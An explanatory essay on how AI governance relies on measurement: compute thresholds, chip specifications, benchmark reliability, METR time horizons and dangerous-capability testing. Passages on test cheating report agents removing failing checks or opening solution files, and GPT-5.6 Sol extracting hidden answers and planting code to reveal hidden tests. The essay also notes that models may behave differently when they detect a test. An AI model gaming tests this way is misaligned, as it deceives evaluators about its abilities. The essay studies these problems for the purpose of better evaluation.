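# Model evaluations, chip benchmarks and scaling laws as evidence for AI governance

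## What is measured and which decisions use it

Governments and AI companies use measurements to decide which chips a firm may export, which AI models carry extra legal duties, and what safeguards a new model needs before release. Some of these measurements cover what models can do, and others cover the speed and number of the chips behind them. Researchers also fit curves that relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used for it, and forecasters extend these curves into the future. A number is easier to write into a rule than a judgement, but whether it belongs there depends on how people produced it and what they use it for.

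### Models, chips and FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In training, a developer has the model predict each next word fragment in huge quantities of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model's average error on text is called its loss. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using example answers, human ratings or problems whose solutions a program can check, until the model works as an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The weights no longer change, but inference still takes computation, and many models solve harder problems when their operators let them compute for longer on each one.

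Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. It also fetches numbers from its memory and exchanges results with other chips, and it does no arithmetic while it waits for them. Engineers therefore distinguish a chip's theoretical peak speed from its utilisation, the share of that peak that a real workload achieves.

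One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. People easily confuse the two, which differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s together. They would finish a training run of 10²³ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. The business news site PYMNTS, reporting on European guidelines for AI models, gave a training total of 10²⁴ as operations "per second", a speed that would require a billion of these chips at full peak. The usual policy term, "compute", adds to the confusion because it can mean either the amount of calculation or the hardware capacity to do it.

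A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or chips. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions and for a stated purpose, for instance whether it can break into a simulated company network. The evaluation may use a benchmark or consist of experts probing the model for weeks. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss or another result from model size, the amount of data and compute.

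### Decisions and the numbers behind them

| Decision | Measurement | What the number stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI chips need a US export licence | Chip specifications, chiefly peak speed times the bit length of the numbers | How useful the chip is for advanced AI |
| Which models carry the heaviest duties under the EU AI Act, and which developers the frontier-AI laws of California and New York cover | Training compute, in FLOP | How capable the model is |
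| Which safeguards a company applies under its own safety framework | Capability evaluations | How much harm the model could help someone do |
| Which models US agencies ask to see before release | Classified benchmarks of hacking ability | The danger to computer systems |
| Where to set a threshold, and when to expect models to cross it | Scaling laws and historical trends | Future capability |

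Most of these measurements are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for something that is hard to measure. One practical reason for lawmakers to accept them is that they are available early. A chip maker knows a chip's specifications before selling it, and a developer can calculate the compute of a training run before starting it. But nobody can evaluate a capability until a model that might have it exists. By then, the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally.

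American federal policy has moved from compute towards tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used training compute to determine which models' developers had to report to the government. Under its successor in this area, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

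### Technical AI governance as a field

Until recently, few people worked on the quality of these measurements with policy in mind. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an essay for technically skilled readers, describes technical work, distinct from safety research and policy advocacy, that contributes "mainly by improving the chances that AI governance interventions succeed". It cites one expert's estimate that about 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing this work with a focus on large-scale risks. Much of the essay concerns enforcement, such as devices on chips that count computations, but it also includes a forecasting task for regulation, which is to work out how many FLOP of training should mark a model as highly risky. The first version missed or underplayed model evaluations and forecasts of hardware trends, and a later update added both.

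*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what technical methods could do at the time. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but no evaluations existed for many kinds of risk. Compute rules had a different weakness, because no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model.

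The survey that followed, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), had more than 30 contributors and defined the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It covers much more than measurement, including access to models, security and the verification of developers' claims. It describes the assessment of large general-purpose models as "more an art than a science". The team's summary for the European think tank interface, also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, states that current evaluations "lack robustness, reliability, and validity, especially for foundation models". That judgement was about the tests of 2024 and early 2025, but the same three criteria apply to any of the measurements in the table.

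### Reliability, validity and the decision

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model has an even chance of solving each. Its expected score is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points, so nearly one run in five will score 55 or higher. A company that requires safeguards at a score of 55 would impose them after some runs of the same model and not others. Averaging several runs reduces this error. But if the score also depends on incidental choices, such as the wording of the instructions, the measurement lacks robustness, and averaging runs with the same wording doesn't help because each run repeats the same error.

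Validity is harder to establish. A measurement is valid if it captures what people use it to judge, and Reuel and colleagues distinguish several ways it can fail. A test lacks internal validity if its result reflects the testers' method more than the model. It lacks construct validity if its tasks do not capture the concept. Their example is MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, where it remains unclear how well correct answers indicate understanding. A test lacks ecological validity if its results do not carry over to conditions outside the test, as may happen when real users give vague requests to a model that scores well on its own.

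A measurement can be reliable and still be a poor basis for a decision. Everyone who reads a chip's data sheet gets the same figure, but Nvidia's A800 complied with the American export controls of October 2022 and could still perform complex AI tasks. It sold very well in China until the US government revised the rules a year later.

Even a reliable and valid measurement may not support the decision based on it. A model that passes a test can do the task, but a model that fails may also be able to do it, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools (the effort to find them is called elicitation). Reuel and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm. A decision to release a model because it failed to do a harmful task therefore also depends on a judgement about how hard the testers tried. A model's ability to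 help with an attack is likewise not enough to show that a company should withhold it, because the company also has to weigh how well its safeguards work, what attackers can already get elsewhere and what defenders would lose without the model.

Outsiders can check these matters only if they can see the procedure. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are secret. The administration finalised the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, including that developers could otherwise train their models on it.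 But the test can stay secret without one office both setting the standard and applying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director does both, leaving nobody to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the standards independently. That seems right for reliability and validity, though it would leave the public no better informed.

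### A threshold on a proxy: a worked example

Suppose there are eight models and a law that imposes safety duties on every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that we know something no regulator does, each model's true capability for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the duties make sense for any model at 50 or above.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | True capability | Result of the 10²⁵ threshold |
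|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10²⁵ | 80 | Rightly included |
| B | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 | Wrongly included |
| C | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60 | Rightly included |
| D | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 | Wrongly included |
| E | 8 × 10²⁴ | 65 | Wrongly missed |
| F | 4 × 10²⁴ | 55 | Wrongly missed |
| G | 2 × 10²⁴ | 25 | Rightly left out |
| H | 5 × 10²³ | 10 | Rightly left out |

The threshold misclassifies four of the eight models. B is a very large weather model, D's developer used an outdated training method, E learned from the outputs of a bigger model, and F had unusually good data.

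Moving the threshold would not remove the errors, because the models rank differently by compute than by capability. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the law would cover all four dangerous models but still impose needless duties on B and D. At 5 × 10²⁵, it would spare B and D but cover only A, missing the other three dangerous models. The least bad threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which measuring the models cannot determine. If missing one dangerous model does ten times the harm of imposing one needless set of duties, the lower threshold is better. If the reverse is true, the higher one is better.

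The errors also grow with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer could match model C's capability a year later with about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model would be as dangerous as model C but fall below the threshold.

European regulators have met the same problem in deciding which models count as "general-purpose". A working paper used 10²² FLOP as a proxy for generality and capability, and the final guidelines of 2025 raised the figure to 10²³, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission also required that a model be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Even so, a model may qualify below the figure or fail to qualify above it, depending on its "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines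 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Act's higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is meant "to capture the most advanced models". Here too, compute only creates a presumption. The actual criterion in Article 51, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, is "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact whatever its compute. This is a sensible way to use a proxy, since better evidence can overturn the initial classification. However, a developer near the threshold cannot be sure where it stands, and any correction is only as good as the capability tests behind it.

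### Seven ways to produce a number

The measurements in use come from seven designs, which differ above all in how much the researcher controls.

In a controlled test, researchers give a model predefined tasks under conditions they choose. In a human trial, they randomly assign some participants to work with an AI model and others to work without it. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's uplift. A human trial gives more direct evidence about harm than a test of the model alone, but it is slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date before the results appear.

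A chip specification is a property the manufacturer states, such as peak speed. Measured performance comes from timing a real workload on the chip, so unlike the specification, it includes the time the chip spends waiting for memory and for other chips.

Nobody directly observes the total compute used in a training run, so analysts calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. If any of these figures is off by a factor of two, the total will be too.

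A curve fit, the study design behind scaling laws, uses models that researchers train for the purpose, varying size and data while holding everything else as steady as they can. A historical estimate uses the models and chips that companies have built. These are the systems that policy is about, but their size, data and methods changed together from year to year, so the analyst has to separate the causes statistically.

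## Automated tests of what a model can do

An automated test gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results without a person judging each one. Because the procedure is the same every time, testers can use it to compare many models. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, published its first guidance on such tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover how to interpret the results, and it covers agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, only briefly. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by UK AISI, the British government's testing institute. Agents are harder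 to test, and many of the abilities that worry governments, such as breaking into a computer network, are abilities of agents.

### From task to score

A test consists of items, each a question or task with a rule for judging success. A multiple-choice item is easy to mark, but a model can guess the answer. An open-ended item, such as repairing a faulty program, is closer to real work. If software can check the result, for instance by running the repaired program, marking is quick and consistent. Otherwise, testers often have a second language model mark the answers against a detailed marking scheme. NAAIMES advises testers to compare the second model's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

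The harness is the software that presents each test item to the model, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. It also controls how much the model can still see of its own earlier work, which matters a great deal in a task of several hundred steps.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers might reword a confusing instruction or allow the model more computation per answer. If they make these choices using the same items that produce the final score, they risk fitting the setup to the quirks of those items, and the score will overstate what the model can do on others. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score, which testers do not look at until they have finished tuning. NAAIMES presents these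 percentages as a rule of thumb, but they would work badly for a small benchmark, because only 10 to 15 of 50 problems would remain for the final score.

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item and testers give it five independent attempts. Averaged over all attempts, its score is 30%. If one success in five is enough, a rule called pass@5, the score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If at least three attempts must succeed, it is 16%. All three scores are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked and try again may need only one success, whereas a hospital would want to know how often the first answer is right.

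### Sampling error

Even if testers make all these choices well, the score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model would solve a share p of a large pool of similar items, and the test contains n of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 48% on 50 problems, this gives √(0.48 × 0.52/50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 34% to 62%. If a second model took a different set of 50 problems, its score would have to differ by about 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If both models take the same problems, testers can compare the results problem by problem and usually detect smaller differences, because neither model gets an easier set. Halving the interval requires four times as many problems. Running the same 50 again helps less, because it averages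 out the model's inconsistency but not the effect of chance in choosing the problems.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of 50 problems, the formula gives an error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 6% would fail all 50 about one time in twenty. That same model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts at a real target of similar difficulty. A score of zero on a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, even if the testers elicited its best performance.

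### One model, two harnesses

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, as the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show. A model playing the benchmark's unfamiliar turn-based games gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the model's scores under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

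| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Its best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

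OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had benefited from the same two features. But the comparison that circulated after Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW had published this comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a large improvement, but readers of the first comparison would have credited the model with another 37 points that came from the software around it.

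The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. Testers need the same conditions for every model when ranking models from different companies, but to judge what people could do with a particular model, they need the conditions in which people will use it, including any features its developer supplies. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels. NAAIMES similarly recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way, but says they may adapt the instructions to each model if they want to find out what it is capable of. The higher score is the one that matters for a safety threshold, because a company that tests its model in a poor harness and releases it with a good one has tested a weaker system than the one it sells.

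### Familiar items and faulty items

A model may also score higher on a benchmark than on new questions because it has trained on the benchmark's questions or format. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk but makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Agents may also cheat during the test. NAAIMES lists models that searched for answers online, removed checks that their code was failing or opened solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't require it and scanning the records of each run for cheating.

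Faulty test items can raise or lower scores. If one item in ten rejects correct solutions, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that scores 97% has matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw them in training. If an item accepts incorrect solutions, weak models can score higher than they should.

Faults are common even in carefully built tests. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a new version of its task collection (METR, 2026). It had removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, together 40% of the collection, after these tasks had already been used for a year of widely cited results. It usually did so because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on, though for 13 of the changed tasks it updated only the estimate of how long people take.

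### What the score stands for

A clean test may still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define the capability before they choose a benchmark, to measure its components separately and to explain why the tasks represent it. The network also warns that automated marking favours what a machine can mark, which may not be what the evaluator cares about. Models may also behave differently if something in the input suggests that they are being tested.

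ARC-AGI-3 again provides an example. ARC Prize had expected people to keep completing the games in fewer actions than AI systems. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. It had already said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

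A benchmark that models have nearly mastered can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so a better model could score at most two points higher. Test designers can write harder problems, but scores on the new problems are not comparable with scores on the old ones, so the record of progress starts again. METR devised a measure that avoids this by using human working time, a unit with no upper limit.

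### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that AI companies compete over their scores and investors study METR's chart of these horizons for signs of a slowdown. The chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

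METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, and the longer ones include fixing a subtle bug in a large software library or speeding up code for AI chips. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable measurements, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

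The model then attempts each task six times. METR first tunes the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and after the main runs, human reviewers examine those that software has flagged as possible cheating. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for the shortest tasks to near 0% for the longest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's running record, describes the fit in words. One way to write the curve is

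P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where P(t) is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Take a model with h = 4 hours and, for simplicity, k = 1. Its chance of success is 80% at 1 hour, 50% at 4 hours and 20% at 16 hours. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 1 hour, a quarter of the 50% figure. A flatter curve would put the two further apart.

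A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version of the test. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

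### The series to 2026 and its ceiling

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table below come from the January 2026 release. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so its current figures for these models may differ somewhat.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
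| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January release gives much the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These doubling times depend on the choice of tasks. On the old collection, the figure since 2023 was 165 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR believes that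 the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also replaced its testing software at the same time, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, both well within the confidence intervals.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of long tasks. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The Decoder, a technology news site, counts five tasks of 16 hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude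 Opus 4.6 literally, because the test is nearly saturated and the human times for many of the long tasks are guesses. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the available tasks limit the time horizons it can measure, even though the unit has no upper limit.

A month later, tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed a different weakness, which is that a model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding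 them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because the exclusion leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

No scoring rule solves this problem. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success measures its skill at finding loopholes. The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or over 400 days of progress at 89 days per doubling. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on scores from other benchmarks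 that OpenAI had shared, not on this test. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Tasks, people and the 50% bar

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the test is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times METR uses. METR had itself pointed out that its tasks differ from ordinary work in that software scores every one of them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. It also says that the times reflect someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than an experienced colleague. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a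 whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

METR concedes much of the criticism about the length of the time horizon, but it has a better case on the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length.

Errors in estimating how long tasks take people can also distort METR's time horizons much more than the doubling time. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far the results depend on these times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates task lengths,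 would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did this, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time would be wrong as well. Nobody can check this unless METR releases more data.

Doublings of a model's time horizon also don't all represent the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold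 increases. This makes it risky to interpret a constant doubling time as constant progress in ability, or a shorter one as accelerating progress.

Many readers find the 50% threshold too low, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. With 100 tasks of about the same length, one or two faulty ones would push a perfect model below 99%. METR therefore has a sound technical reason for its choice, but it is not yet known whether the 50% and 80% trends are also similar in real work.

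### Comparison with real research tasks

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies contradict the chart. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In June, METR's method gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the lowest of which was 11.3 hours. A model with that horizon should complete well over half of all tasks of two to four hours.

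The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates, and its tasks depend on knowledge of its own systems. But real work has these features too, so the discrepancy supports Naam's claim about the level. The discrepancy also varies with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

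The same data are less favourable to him on the rate of progress, or at least more ambiguous. I fitted METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using the middle of each range as the task length. On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's rate since 2024 but faster than its rate since 2019. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation agrees with Naam's own finding that progress at 80% success was much slower than the forecasts had predicted. METR defends the 50% bar on the grounds that the 50% and 80% trends are similar, but the calculation suggests that this may not hold outside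 METR's test. If it doesn't, agents are gaining new abilities much faster than they are becoming dependable, and dependability matters more to someone deciding whether to let them work unsupervised.

METR has since changed its own tests in response to some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, covers abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful,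 and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If that account is accurate, the critics were right that automatic scoring had left out an important part of research, but the missing abilities may still improve quickly. Finding out how much people achieve with a model would still take a trial with human participants, because scores on open-ended tasks don't measure it.

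### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters use the doubling time to estimate when models will reach a level that matters for policy. Suppose a government wants new rules in place before AI systems can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, and the best current model has a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, which is about 300 days at 89 days per doubling and about 660 days at 196. A law that takes eighteen months (about 550 days) to pass would be well past the first date but ahead of the second.

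Both doubling times come from the same table of results and differ only in the starting year. The shorter one reflects recent progress but depends on few models, while the longer one includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose developers used different methods and had far smaller budgets. Some independent evidence supports the faster rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But those scores are on a different scale and come from one company.

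The starting point adds at least as much uncertainty as the rate. If the best model were Claude Opus 4.6, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours would leave between 1.3 and 5 doublings to reach 167 hours. At the two doubling times, that would take about 120 to 980 days. A model that reached 167 hours on METR's tasks still could not do a month of an experienced employee's work, for the reasons METR gives. A government could reasonably use this range to decide how soon to start preparing, but it would be unwise to write a date from it into law.

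## Tests run for governments and release decisions

A time horizon measures general progress, but a decision to release a model depends on whether the model could cause particular harms, such as helping someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. Companies and governments run dangerous-capability tests to check for these harms. A low score can become the reason for releasing a model, so an error in such a test matters far more than an error in a ranking.

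### From a threat to a safeguard

AI companies wrote most of the rules that connect test results to decisions. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

These policies rely on capability thresholds. To set one, a company describes a threat and works out which capabilities would let a model make it much more serious. The company then tests each new model, hoping to show that it falls below the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and a cautious company also adds them when its tests are inconclusive. METR found thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as for models that could copy themselves and keep running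 without human help, and for models that could automate AI research.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders don't yet know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, High. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, and it released Astra two days later.

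OpenAI could release Astra despite its "critical" rating because the threshold determines which safeguards the model needs, and OpenAI judged that it had strengthened them enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the model's most powerful cyber functions to a limited group. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even work unrelated to security. Measuring how well safeguards work requires a different kind of test, in which people try to get round them.

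Anthropic's main finding on biological and chemical weapons was that Mythos 5 fell below CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. In the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it), published in June 2026, Anthropic still judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic had to argue that its model lacked a capability, which is much harder than showing that a model has one, as OpenAI had to do for Astra.

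### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, testers have to argue that it would also fail with any instructions, tools and computing time an attacker might try.

UK AISI calls this an "inability" argument, and in 2024 it published a template for one, which AISI lists among its posts. The argument forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. For cyberattacks, it might run as follows:

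1. An attack of the kind in question requires certain skills.
2. The test tasks require the same skills and are no harder than the attack.
3. The model fails the test tasks.
4. The testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would to make it succeed.
5. The model therefore cannot carry out the attack.

Only the third step is a test result. The others are assumptions, and if any of them is false, the conclusion no longer follows. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers' safety plans depend heavily on such tests, although developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". The paper comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on advanced AI, and proposes that regulators require developers to justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outsiders could then see which assumption to challenge, though the requirement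 would not make the assumptions true.

The fourth assumption fails easily. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per task so that it can compare new and old models under the same conditions. With this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. If AISI had used the limited test to decide what GPT-5.5 could not do, it would have underestimated the model because of a limit that any attacker with a larger budget could exceed.

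Testers also have less time than attackers. They may get a model a few weeks before its release, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and can use techniques invented after the tests. The developer may also improve the model after the testers have finished.

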